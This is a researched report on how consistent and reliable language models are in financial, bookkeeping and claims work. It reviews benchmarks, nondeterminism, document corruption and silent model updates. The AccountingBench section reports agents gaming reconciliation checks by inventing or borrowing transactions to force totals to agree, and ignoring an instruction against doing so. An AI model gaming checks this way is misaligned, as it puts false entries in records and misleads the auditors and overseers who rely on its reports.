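The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

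*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, attributes the varying order of addition to the way servers batch requests. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests together. The software adds in a fixed order for a batch of a given size, but it splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the output for one claim can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, even though no information passes between their requests. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a chip's many cores finish their work at unpredictable moments.

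Most of these differences are too small to matter. But when two tokens, say "approve" and "refer", have almost the same score, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterward depends on that choice.

Thinking Machines gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct.

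Rewriting the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch made all 1,000 texts come out identical. The new software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. An insurer can make this change only if it runs its own copy of the model.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics processors, like batch size, can change a model's output at temperature zero. The effect is strongest in models that reason before they answer, because an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows. A customer of a hosted service has no control over which processors it uses. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*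 that the service is likely to send successive requests to different processors. They repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating around their averages.

### Five models and three financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) measured how consistently five models did three financial tasks. The models answered questions about the annual reports of three large banks, such as the size of JPMorgan's credit losses in 2023, from passages that a search program had retrieved. They also turned a plain request, such as a total across all transactions, into a database query, and wrote a short client message with a fixed disclaimer. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. Two outputs counted as the same only if every character matched.

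The table gives the percentage of identical outputs, first at temperature zero and then at 0.2. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Model | Answers from documents | Database queries | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 / 56.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Granite 3 8B | 100 / 87.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
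| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 / 56.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3 / 25 | 100 / 100 | 87.5 / 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5 / 12.5 | 12.5 / 31.3 | 12.5 / 12.5 |

At temperature zero, the two smallest models gave the same output every time on every task. The largest did so in 2 of 16 runs (12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36.0%). Database queries stayed the same for four of the five models. Answers from documents varied more, probably because an answer from a long report can be phrased in more ways than a query for a total from a small database. Some of the variation in the researchers' earlier runs occurred because the search program returned passages in a changing order, so they fixed the order for this experiment.

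Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. They rate the 120-billion-parameter model "non-compliant" and attribute its variation to its scale and architecture.

### Whether small models suit regulated work

The experiment does not establish that size causes the variation. It includes only one model of 120 billion parameters, which differs from the others in more than size. For example, it reasons before it answers, which is known to amplify rounding differences. Thinking Machines tested a model almost twice as large, and it produced 1,000 identical texts once the serving software had changed. This is strong evidence that large models are not inherently unrepeatable. An insurer that rents a large model running on the provider's usual serving software may still see variation, which is a reason to ask about that software before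 ruling out the model.

The samples are also small. When all 16 outputs are identical, the confidence interval for the rate of identical outputs is 80.6% to 100%. A model that departed from its usual output one time in ten would produce 16 identical outputs about 19% of the time. The difference between the smallest models and the largest is too big to be chance, but the perfect scores are weak evidence of perfect repeatability. Some of the other figures look like noise. At temperature 0.2, Qwen's document answers were identical in 56% of runs with one request at a time, 94% with four at once and 56% with sixteen.

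Both authors work for IBM, which makes Granite and hosted four of the five models on its cloud service. IBM benefits if banks prefer small models. However, Qwen, made by IBM's competitor Alibaba, matched Granite at temperature zero, so favouritism doesn't obviously explain the result. The authors published their code and the records of the runs.

A more serious problem is that the measure treats harmless rewording as failure. "We have approved your claim" and "Your claim has been approved" count as different outputs, although the claimant gets the same money. A second measure counted only changes to citations and numbers. For Qwen's document answers at temperature 0.2, 44% of the outputs differed in wording, while the share with a changed fact ranged from zero to 37.5%. The headline figures do not separate harmless rewording from changes of fact.

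### When the decision itself changes

Later experiments compared decisions instead of wording. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed repeated runs on 50 invented alerts about suspicious transactions, each of which the model could dismiss, investigate or escalate. Qwen2.5 7B made the same decision on every run of each alert. GPT-OSS 20B did so for 86% of the alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 for 82%, Claude Opus 4 for 72% and two Gemini models for 68%.

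The comparison makes the hosted models look more consistent, because the Claude and Gemini models ran three times on each alert and the other two ran eight times. A model that makes its usual decision 90% of the time has a 73% chance of making it on all three runs, but only a 43% chance of making it on all eight. The recording program also entered "investigate" whenever it could not read a decision, so some recorded decisions may not be the models' own.

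Newer models are not clearly steadier. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 cases, half of them transaction alerts and half errors in financial data. On average, the most common decision on a case accounted for about 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's. This measure is more forgiving than the one behind the 82% figure, because a case still scores 67% when one of its three runs differs. An average of 94–95% could therefore mean that the decision changed on as many as 15–17% of cases. The older Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 16–18% of similar cases.

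Other tests show far less variation. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 32 credit, trading, money-laundering and portfolio cases. The model made its usual decision for the case in 959 of 960 runs. In the other run, it referred a clear credit approval to a person, citing a single delinquency. A reviewer who saw only that run would probably have found the decision reasonable. Han presents this as proof that such changes happen but does not estimate a rate from one event. A test of 16 runs would have missed it about 98% of the time.

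Differences in the cases tested probably explain much of the disagreement between these results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older OpenAI models repeatedly judged which of two answers was better, with random sampling on. Their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average, but never on roughly a third of the 29 questions and about half the time on the worst ones. A test made up of clear cases will therefore make almost any model look consistent. An insurer that wants to know how often its own model's decisions flip has to rerun its own claims, including the borderline ones.

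The first control that Khatchadourian and Franco recommend is setting the temperature to zero, but this is no longer always possible. Han found that Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature. Even where the setting remains, it does not guarantee the same decision every time on a hosted service. At temperature zero, an older Claude model changed its decision in 1 of 320 runs, while a small Llama model on a local machine never changed its decision in 320 runs.

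An insurer seldom receives exactly the same claim twice. More often, two customers describe the same kind of loss in different words. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested whether a model would make the same decision about awarding money when a complaint was rewritten in a different style. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% of the time with GPT-5-mini. The researchers also tried Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, and applied a fixed threshold to its score. On the first set of complaints, the decisions differed 3.3% of the time. Averaging the score over six different orders of the options reduced this only to 3.2%. The scores became smoother, but versions of some complaints still fell just on either side of the threshold.

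### Consistent and wrong

In the burst pipe example, the correct payment is $1,340. Suppose one model never subtracts the $500 deductible and pays $1,840 in all 1,000 runs. Another pays $1,340 in 970 runs and refers the claim to staff in the other 30. The first model scores 100% for consistency and the second scores 97%. Over 1,000 such claims, the first would overpay by $500,000, while the second would add $180 in review costs at $6 each.

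Real models can also repeat the same wrong answer. In *DFAH-Bench*, a small Granite model compared pairs of financial records under a rule that any difference of $10 or more must be escalated. For one pair that differed by $20, the model returned "investigate" all three times it was run.

In a larger test in the same work, the more consistent of two models was much less accurate, so a bank that chose by consistency would have picked the worse one. The models had to allow, block or send for review the actions that a banking assistant proposed in 108 situations with known correct answers. Jev repeated its verdict 98.7% of the time but was right 54.5% of the time. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash repeated its verdict 93.1% of the time and was right 82.6% of the time. Jev was wrong on all three tries in 46 situations, and DeepSeek in 9. Jev also allowed the action in 36 of 108 requests where the evidence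 for it was missing.

A system can become more consistent because it has stopped distinguishing between cases. Han built chains of agents from a small Llama model, with each layer working from the previous layer's reports. Agreement between runs rose from 75% with five agents to 87.5% with forty. But the forty-agent chain escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, some of which a single agent had cleared.

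Inconsistency, on the other hand, does reveal something about accuracy. If two runs on the same claim give different decisions and only one decision can be correct, at least one of the runs is wrong. So if d is the share of pairs that disagree,

error rate ≥ d / 2

For GPT-5-mini's 6.3%, this means at least 3% of its decisions on the complaints were wrong, provided each complaint has a single correct outcome. The formula gives no upper limit, so a model whose runs never disagree could have any error rate up to 100%.

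### Being right every time

A stricter test requires a model to be both correct and consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark from November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model passes a group only if it is consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants.

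The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the stricter rule they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Part of this drop is expected because small error rates compound, and four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be correct will all be correct only 89% of the time. All five models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could solve these problems but did not do so reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

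These figures probably overstate how often leading models fail at easy work. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. The questions also differ from insurance claims. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. An insurer whose model reads photographed invoices also relies on visual perception, so it should test the model on several photographs of the same invoice, not only on repeated runs of one image.

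## Experiments with bookkeeping, documents and record-changing agents

A model that keeps a company's accounts starts each month with the balances it left at the end of the month before, whereas a model that reads single invoices starts afresh with each one. Tests of bookkeeping can therefore show what happens when a model has to build on its own mistakes.

### A year of one company's books

In July 2025 Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test of whether language models could keep the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models worked through a year of records from the company's bank, card, payroll and payment services. For each month they had to assign every transaction to an account, make any adjustments and reconcile the ledger with the bank statements. Penrose compared the resulting balances with those prepared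 by certified accountants.

Members of the team described the design in a Hacker News discussion. The team gave each model the company's list of accounts, eight months of past transactions as a guide, and tools for querying the data and running code. They cleared each model's working memory every month, but it could still look up its earlier entries and notes.

After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountants', according to the results quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Penrose's launch comment names Claude 4 and Grok 4 as the models that started best. But errors then accumulated in every model's books, and overall balances ended up off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

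The models nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. Penrose, as quoted by a reader on frontpage, explains that a model can get past the check by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up". One agent, stuck on a difference it could not explain, wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Human bookkeepers sometimes do this too, and call the entry a plug. Penrose had explicitly told the models not to game the checks. The instruction reduced the behaviour at first, but the models eventually ignored it.

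The team described these errors as closer to gaming the check than to pure hallucination. The distinction matters for the remedy, because better document reading would not help a model that has read the documents correctly and then forces the totals to agree. It would matter little to an auditor, since either kind of error may leave a transaction in the ledger that never happened.

### How one wrong entry carries forward

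Suppose the company bills a customer $5,000 in January. The ledger records a $5,000 sale and a $5,000 debt owed by the customer. The customer pays that month, but the model classifies the deposit as a new sale instead of a payment of the debt. The bank balance is correct, so the bank reconciliation passes. But January's sales are $5,000 too high, and the customer still appears to owe $5,000.

In February the false debt is part of the opening balance. The model compares the ledger with the billing system's list of unpaid invoices and finds a difference of $5,000. None of February's transactions explains it, because the mistake was in January. The model no longer has its January reasoning in memory, so to fix the mistake it has to search the old entries for the misclassified deposit.

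If an agent doesn't find the cause of a difference between totals, it can leave the difference alone or force the totals to agree. For example, it might match customer B's $5,000 payment to customer A's old debt. Customer A's account is then correct, but customer B appears not to have paid. The company may later chase customer B for money it has already received, and whoever investigates has to undo two wrong entries instead of one.

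Penrose saw larger versions of this, including one in which the ledger's opening bank balance differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. Models in this position tended to do nothing, or to make a quick first pass without removing duplicates, which made the next month even harder. Claude also often stopped using a tool for the rest of the session after the tool had failed two or three times, sometimes even after fixing the bug.

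Errors can also spread when a model uses past entries as a guide. Claude recorded the cost of hosting the company's product as a software subscription, although the company counted hosting as a cost of sales. The mistake doesn't change total spending, so a bank reconciliation won't reveal it. When the next hosting bill arrives, a model that looks up how the last one was recorded will find the misclassified entry. One reader objected that an accountant cannot know such details without being told. The team replied that the eight months of past transactions included correctly classified hosting bills.

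AccountingBench is good evidence of how errors carry forward, but a poor guide to how often current models make them, because it covers one company and models from mid-2025. Penrose also ran each model three times and charted the run with the best final accuracy, so the typical run was probably worse than the published one. But the team expected a more rigid set-up that left less to the model's discretion to do considerably better.

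### Accounting tests from 2026

Scores on shorter accounting tasks have risen quickly. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, gives models 101 tasks in eight categories and marks each answer right or wrong. In one task, a company pays Staples $450 and the model has to name the right account, such as office supplies. The best model in the first round scored about 66% (DualEntry, *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*). The best score rose to 77.3% by March 2026 (Chun, 2026, *AI Accounting Benchmark*) and then to 79.2% (DualEntry, 2026, *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark*). In August, Grok 4.5 scored 84.2% (Abaza, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*).

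Some of the rise may come from how the test was run. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6% in March and 80.2% in August. A model rarely improves that much under an unchanged name, so it is more likely that DualEntry changed the set-up or ran the model badly the first time. The order of the leaders means little, because the top score of 84.2% is 85 correct answers, only one more than each of the two runners-up. DualEntry's reporting is also careless in places. In a guest article for CFO.com, Chun gives GPT-4's score as 39.8%, while the leaderboard lists it as 19.8%.

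The results by category are more useful to a firm deciding what to automate. In Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, an engineer who built the test said that a model can score 92% at classifying transactions but 30–40% at creating journal entries, which need exact amounts on every line. Some models failed at bank reconciliation because they made up intermediate steps. ERP News reports scores above 90% for both classification and journal entries, with a sharp fall at month-end close. The two accounts may describe different models or rounds of testing. Each category has only 12 or 13 questions, so 92% means 12 out of 13.

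Digits, another seller of accounting software, tests only classification. In its *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, general-purpose models and outsourced accountants classified the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses, and a panel of professional accountants set the correct answers. Five models beat the outsourced accountants, a first in Digits' tests. The best model scored 81%, or 87% with extra tools and instructions. *Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, January 2026) had reported no general-purpose model above 73%.

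Digits' own product scored highest, at 97.8%, but Digits ran the test, so the figure deserves some suspicion. The finding that general models now beat outsourced accountants is easier to believe, because it makes Digits' product look less necessary. A company's own bookkeeper, who knows what each supplier is for, would be harder to beat. The best general model, at 81%, still put 380 of the 2,000 transactions in the wrong account.

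Neither test shows whether newer models avoid the decline that Penrose found, because the tasks are separate and an error in one doesn't affect the next. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes longer tasks, but it is not fully independent either, because Ramp makes an accounting agent. More than 40 accounting professionals wrote 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies at month-end, with an average of 13.7 marking criteria per task. Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria, 56.4%, with a budget of $50 per task, but only 11.8% with a budget of $1. A firm that limits its spending on computing may therefore get much worse bookkeeping than the published score suggests.

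Models rarely solved a task completely. Mercor ran every model eight times on each task, and the most consistent one, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved only 2.6% of tasks on all eight runs. Most failures by the top three models were reasoning errors rather than failures to find information. A model might correctly identify a discrepancy and then contradict its own finding in the final journal entry, which goes into the system of record.

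The 2.6% figure is probably too low, because the AI judge that marks the work disagrees with expert graders 3% of the time. If the judge randomly failed 3% of the criteria an agent had met, even a perfect agent would pass every criterion on an average task only about 66% of the time, and would do so on eight runs in a row only 4% of the time. Real marking errors are probably less random, so the effect should be smaller. Such errors also can't easily explain the 58% of tasks that no model fully solved on any run.

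### Agents that change records under a written policy

Bookkeeping tests compare entries with an accountant's answer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a database check for agents that serve customers. The agent receives a written policy and tools that read and change records, and a second language model plays the customer. The researchers write each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer any required figures.

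This check accepts any wording and any route to the right result, but it fails an agent that adds an unrequested refund or changes the wrong order. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still pass after breaking policy, for example by returning an item without getting the customer's confirmation. Every failure scores zero, whether the agent wrongly left a record untouched or refunded the wrong order.

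The same paper introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The published score is the average across tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has a pass^1 of 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes, so its pass^4 is 21%.

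In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its chance of completing the same task in all of eight attempts (pass^8) was about 25%. Leading models now routinely exceed 80% on a single attempt at the older tasks. But some high scores have been unsound. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

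*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder version, τ-Banking, in which the agent must find the policy before following it. The fictional bank has 698 documents, and a typical task requires information from about 19 of them. In one task, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles the requests in the order the customer made them will fail.

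The best result in the original tests was 25.5% on a single attempt. When the researchers supplied exactly the documents each task required, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still scored only 39.7%, so searching was only part of the difficulty. In about 4% of failures, the agent took the customer's word for something it could have checked. For example, many agents applied a credit because the customer said the bank had approved the dispute, even though the system showed it was still under review. A claims agent with the same weakness would pay a claimant who said that an adjuster had agreed.

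Scores have since doubled. Sierra, which developed the test and sells customer-service agents, reports in its update *τ-knowledge* (2026) that GPT-5.5 scores 37.4% on a single attempt and 20.6% on pass^4. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test independently of Sierra, reports newer results in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where Qwen3.8 Max scores 51.3%, Grok 4.6 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 50.5%. These three are effectively tied, since one task is worth about one percentage point in the original set of 97.

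If GPT-5.5 had the same 37.4% chance of success on every task, its pass^4, the share of tasks it completes in all four attempts, would be only 2%. The actual figure is 20.6%, which means that it completes some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. An insurer whose agent behaved like this could find out which kinds of request it handles reliably and automate only those, which would be impossible if the failures were random.

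The single-attempt score is a better estimate than pass^4 of the share of customers whom the agent serves correctly, because each customer makes a request once. This holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones, and here they probably don't, because the designers deliberately chose complicated cases. An insurer whose claims are mostly routine should expect a success rate higher than 51%.

### Documents that pass through many edits

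When a language model edits a document, such as a claim file or a ledger kept as text, it often rewrites the whole document and may change any part of it, whereas a database tool changes only one field. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research measured this damage using real documents from 52 fields of work.

The researchers asked the model to edit a document and then reverse the edit, so they could check the result against the original without an answer key. One of the documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original ledger. A program scores how similar the two versions' contents are, ignoring harmless changes of layout. The researchers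 repeated this with different pairs of edits until the model had made 20 edits.

| Model | Similarity after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe error by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

Severe errors, meaning losses of at least 10 percentage points in a single pair of edits, caused about 80% of the total damage. The leading models returned the document almost intact in most rounds, then spoiled a large part of it in one round. An employee who checked the first few edits would therefore probably find nothing wrong and might stop checking.

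Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the leading models mostly changed it. A changed amount is harder to notice than a missing line because the number of entries still matches. Results were worse for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4's similarity score was 91% for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% for those of about 10,000.

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for running code and for reading and writing files, and the final scores fell by six points on average. The models often rewrote whole files even though the tools let them change a single line, so supplying a safer method doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The researchers used a basic set-up and chose edits that a short program could not do alone, so better tools might still help.

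Each type of document has its own scoring formula, so a similarity score of 75% does not mean that a quarter of the entries are wrong. The figures also come from models of early 2026, and models have improved quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7%, against 71.5% for GPT-5.4 sixteen months later. The damage also depends heavily on the material, as 17 of the 19 models could edit Python code without loss.

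For structured records, the insurer can avoid most of this risk by having the agent submit only the changed field and letting ordinary code write it to the record. Free text is harder to protect. If several agents successively rewrite the notes on a long-running injury claim, a changed date or a dropped symptom may affect the decision months later, and no database rule will flag it. Keeping every earlier version at least lets someone trace when the notes changed.

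### Guessing when the answer is missing

These tests mix several kinds of failure, so they do not show how often a model makes something up because it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis tests this separately with AA-Omniscience, which measures factual recall and hallucination across various subjects.

A hallucination rate is easy to misread, because its denominator may leave out every question that the model answered correctly:

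hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer to them instead of declining. It has to be read together with how many such questions there are. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 59 wrong and declines 41. Its hallucination rate is 59%, but it gave false answers to only 5.9% of all the questions. Another model answers 500 correctly, gets 55 wrong and declines 445. Its rate is 11%, although it gave almost as many false answers.

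A model reading an invoice seldom has to rely on memory. Most errors on clearly printed fields are misreadings, which a test of factual recall does not measure. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 invoices, 200 have no date. If the rates carried over exactly, a model with a 59% rate would invent 118 dates and one with a 4% rate would invent 8. If the first model also misreads 1% of the printed dates and the second misreads 3%, they make another 98 and 294 errors. The first model then has 216 wrong dates in total, and the second, which guesses less, has 302.

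The rates may not apply even to the missing dates. A model may recognise a visible blank on a page more easily than a gap in what it remembers. But if a form requires a value in every field, the model could be more likely to make one up. In the cheque test by Choi and colleagues, which is closer to the insurer's situation, models often filled in an amount that the researchers had blacked out.

An insurer can measure the risk that a model will invent missing values by blanking out known values on copies of its own invoices and counting how often the model fills them in. If the model leaves every blank field empty on 300 representative invoices, the true rate of invention is probably below 1%.

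## Measurements of models changing while in use

A test result applies to the model as it was on the day of the test. If an insurer measures how often a model invents dates and the provider alters the model a month later, the insurer no longer knows the rate. Researchers have tried to find out how often such changes happen, and providers have occasionally explained one. Other researchers have measured how the performance of the older predictive models used in credit, fraud and claims declines over time.

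### Two versions of GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same eight sets of tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that worked without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 98% to 22%.

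Run-to-run variation cannot explain changes this large. When the researchers gave the opinion survey to the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed. Few studies of deployed models include even this check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that neither this study nor several later ones state the smallest change they could have detected.

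But some of the drops reflected the format of the output rather than the model's ability. The June version of GPT-4 put marks around its code that display it neatly on a web page but stop it from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs worked, compared with 52% in March. Format also exaggerated one improvement. GPT-4's score in a system that looks up facts on Wikipedia rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the system often could not read the March version's replies.

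Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study's results for prime numbers showed a change in the model's behaviour but did not show a loss of ability. The first version of the study tested only primes, and Business Insider reported that accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

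Chen and colleagues then added composites to their test. The old and new figures together imply that the March version got about 70% of the composites right. That score probably overstates its ability, because about four in five composites in the range they used are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors. The March version could probably recognise easy composites and guessed on the rest.

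An insurer's software may break when a model's output format changes, just as it may when the model's ability declines. In one test, the instruction was to answer yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because it had started to capitalise the word. A program that looks for "[yes]" will reject "[Yes]". This fault is easy to fix and usually easy to notice, because the program stops. Chishti and colleagues saw similar problems in a small trial of seven Claude models. Code for databases and logins stayed stable from one model to the next, but structured data changed more, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an unrequested extra layer.

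Changed answers in a valid format are more dangerous, and average accuracy can hide them. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The net fall of 4.2 points could mean that as many as 8.2% of answers became wrong while 4.0% became right. An insurer that tracked only average accuracy could therefore miss nearly half of the new errors.

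Chishti and colleagues mistakenly cite the fall from 52% to 10% as drift without a version change. Chen and colleagues found it by comparing two dated versions that customers could select by name. Their study shows how much an update can change a model's results, but not how often providers update models without saying so.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes of the second kind. For more than four months in 2025, they sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 providers. An endpoint is an address where a provider serves a particular model. A statistical test compared the probabilities each endpoint returned for the first token of its reply with those from the day before. The test flagged 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven providers.

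The observation periods add up to 42.8 years, so an endpoint changed about once every 14 months on average. An insurer that relied on three typical endpoints could expect two or three changes a year. The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks had nine suspected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, while OpenAI had none in 6.9. The OpenAI result is reassuring but not conclusive, because it is compatible with a true rate of about one change every two and a half years. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which many companies host because anyone can download them. Customers might expect these models to be the most stable, since the published weights do not change.

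The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed a specific change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

A detected change may be harmless. At one provider, Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because somebody made a superficial edit to the software that splits text into tokens. A move to new processors, a repaired fault or a better model could also be detected as changes. Nobody checked whether the endpoints had become worse at any task.

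The count may also be too low. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual fluctuation, so they would have missed small ones. They could monitor only endpoints that return probabilities. About 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, did so. The rate among the others could be higher or lower.

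Public documents seldom let a customer determine whether a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose. All nine developers offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, and eight published release notes. Only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the developer's published safety tests. Even with a dated name, a customer has to rely on the provider's word that the model has stayed the same.

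The general model name "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in nineteen months. Customers could have learned of each release from DeepSeek's release notes, but an insurer's claims system that called "deepseek-chat" throughout would have switched models without anyone at the insurer deciding to.

The choice of host also matters, because hosts can store a model's weights with fewer digits to save money, which may alter its output. Only one of the seven, Together AI, disclosed this for each model. Another host, Replicate, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so a customer can check later that it is the same. Better disclosure is therefore technically possible, at least for models that a host runs from published weights. Abraham and Bucknall studied documents rather than the models' behaviour, and one person did the scoring, although a second checked the evidence. Their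 results show that customers often can't tell whether a model has changed, but changes may still be rare.

A model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's documentation, "gpt-5-chat-latest" points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is using. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested it in early October 2025 with 14 long conversations in which another model played a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories. The paper compared the results with those of SpiralBench, a separate project that had used the same opening prompts in mid-August. Harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August, but less common than helpful behaviour in October.

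Fourteen conversations are a small sample, and different people ran the two tests. But GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a difference in method is less likely to have caused the reversal. The change was also an improvement. Conversations about conspiracies reveal little about how well the model reads invoices, and the August and October versions may have read them equally well. But the two tests do show that an insurer's results for a general model name can be out of date within two months.

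### Faults that degrade answers without an outage

Outsiders can detect that something has changed, but they usually have to guess at the cause. Providers know more, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account. On August 5, 2025, some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs, which kept returning answers, but worse ones. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

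Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, which a customer would notice. The other came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token. The same request might work once and fail the next time. In a payment field, the most probable token is usually the correct number, so a fault like this could change $1,340 to a wrong amount that still looks valid.

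Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic began deploying a fix for the routing fault on September 4, 30 days after the fault began, and finished deploying it on Amazon's cloud service on September 18. The company says its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

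An insurer's own audits would probably have missed the early stage. If the insurer handled 50,000 claims a month with one request each, a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect 400 claims. A random audit of 200 claims would include one or two of them, and the model might still have handled those correctly.

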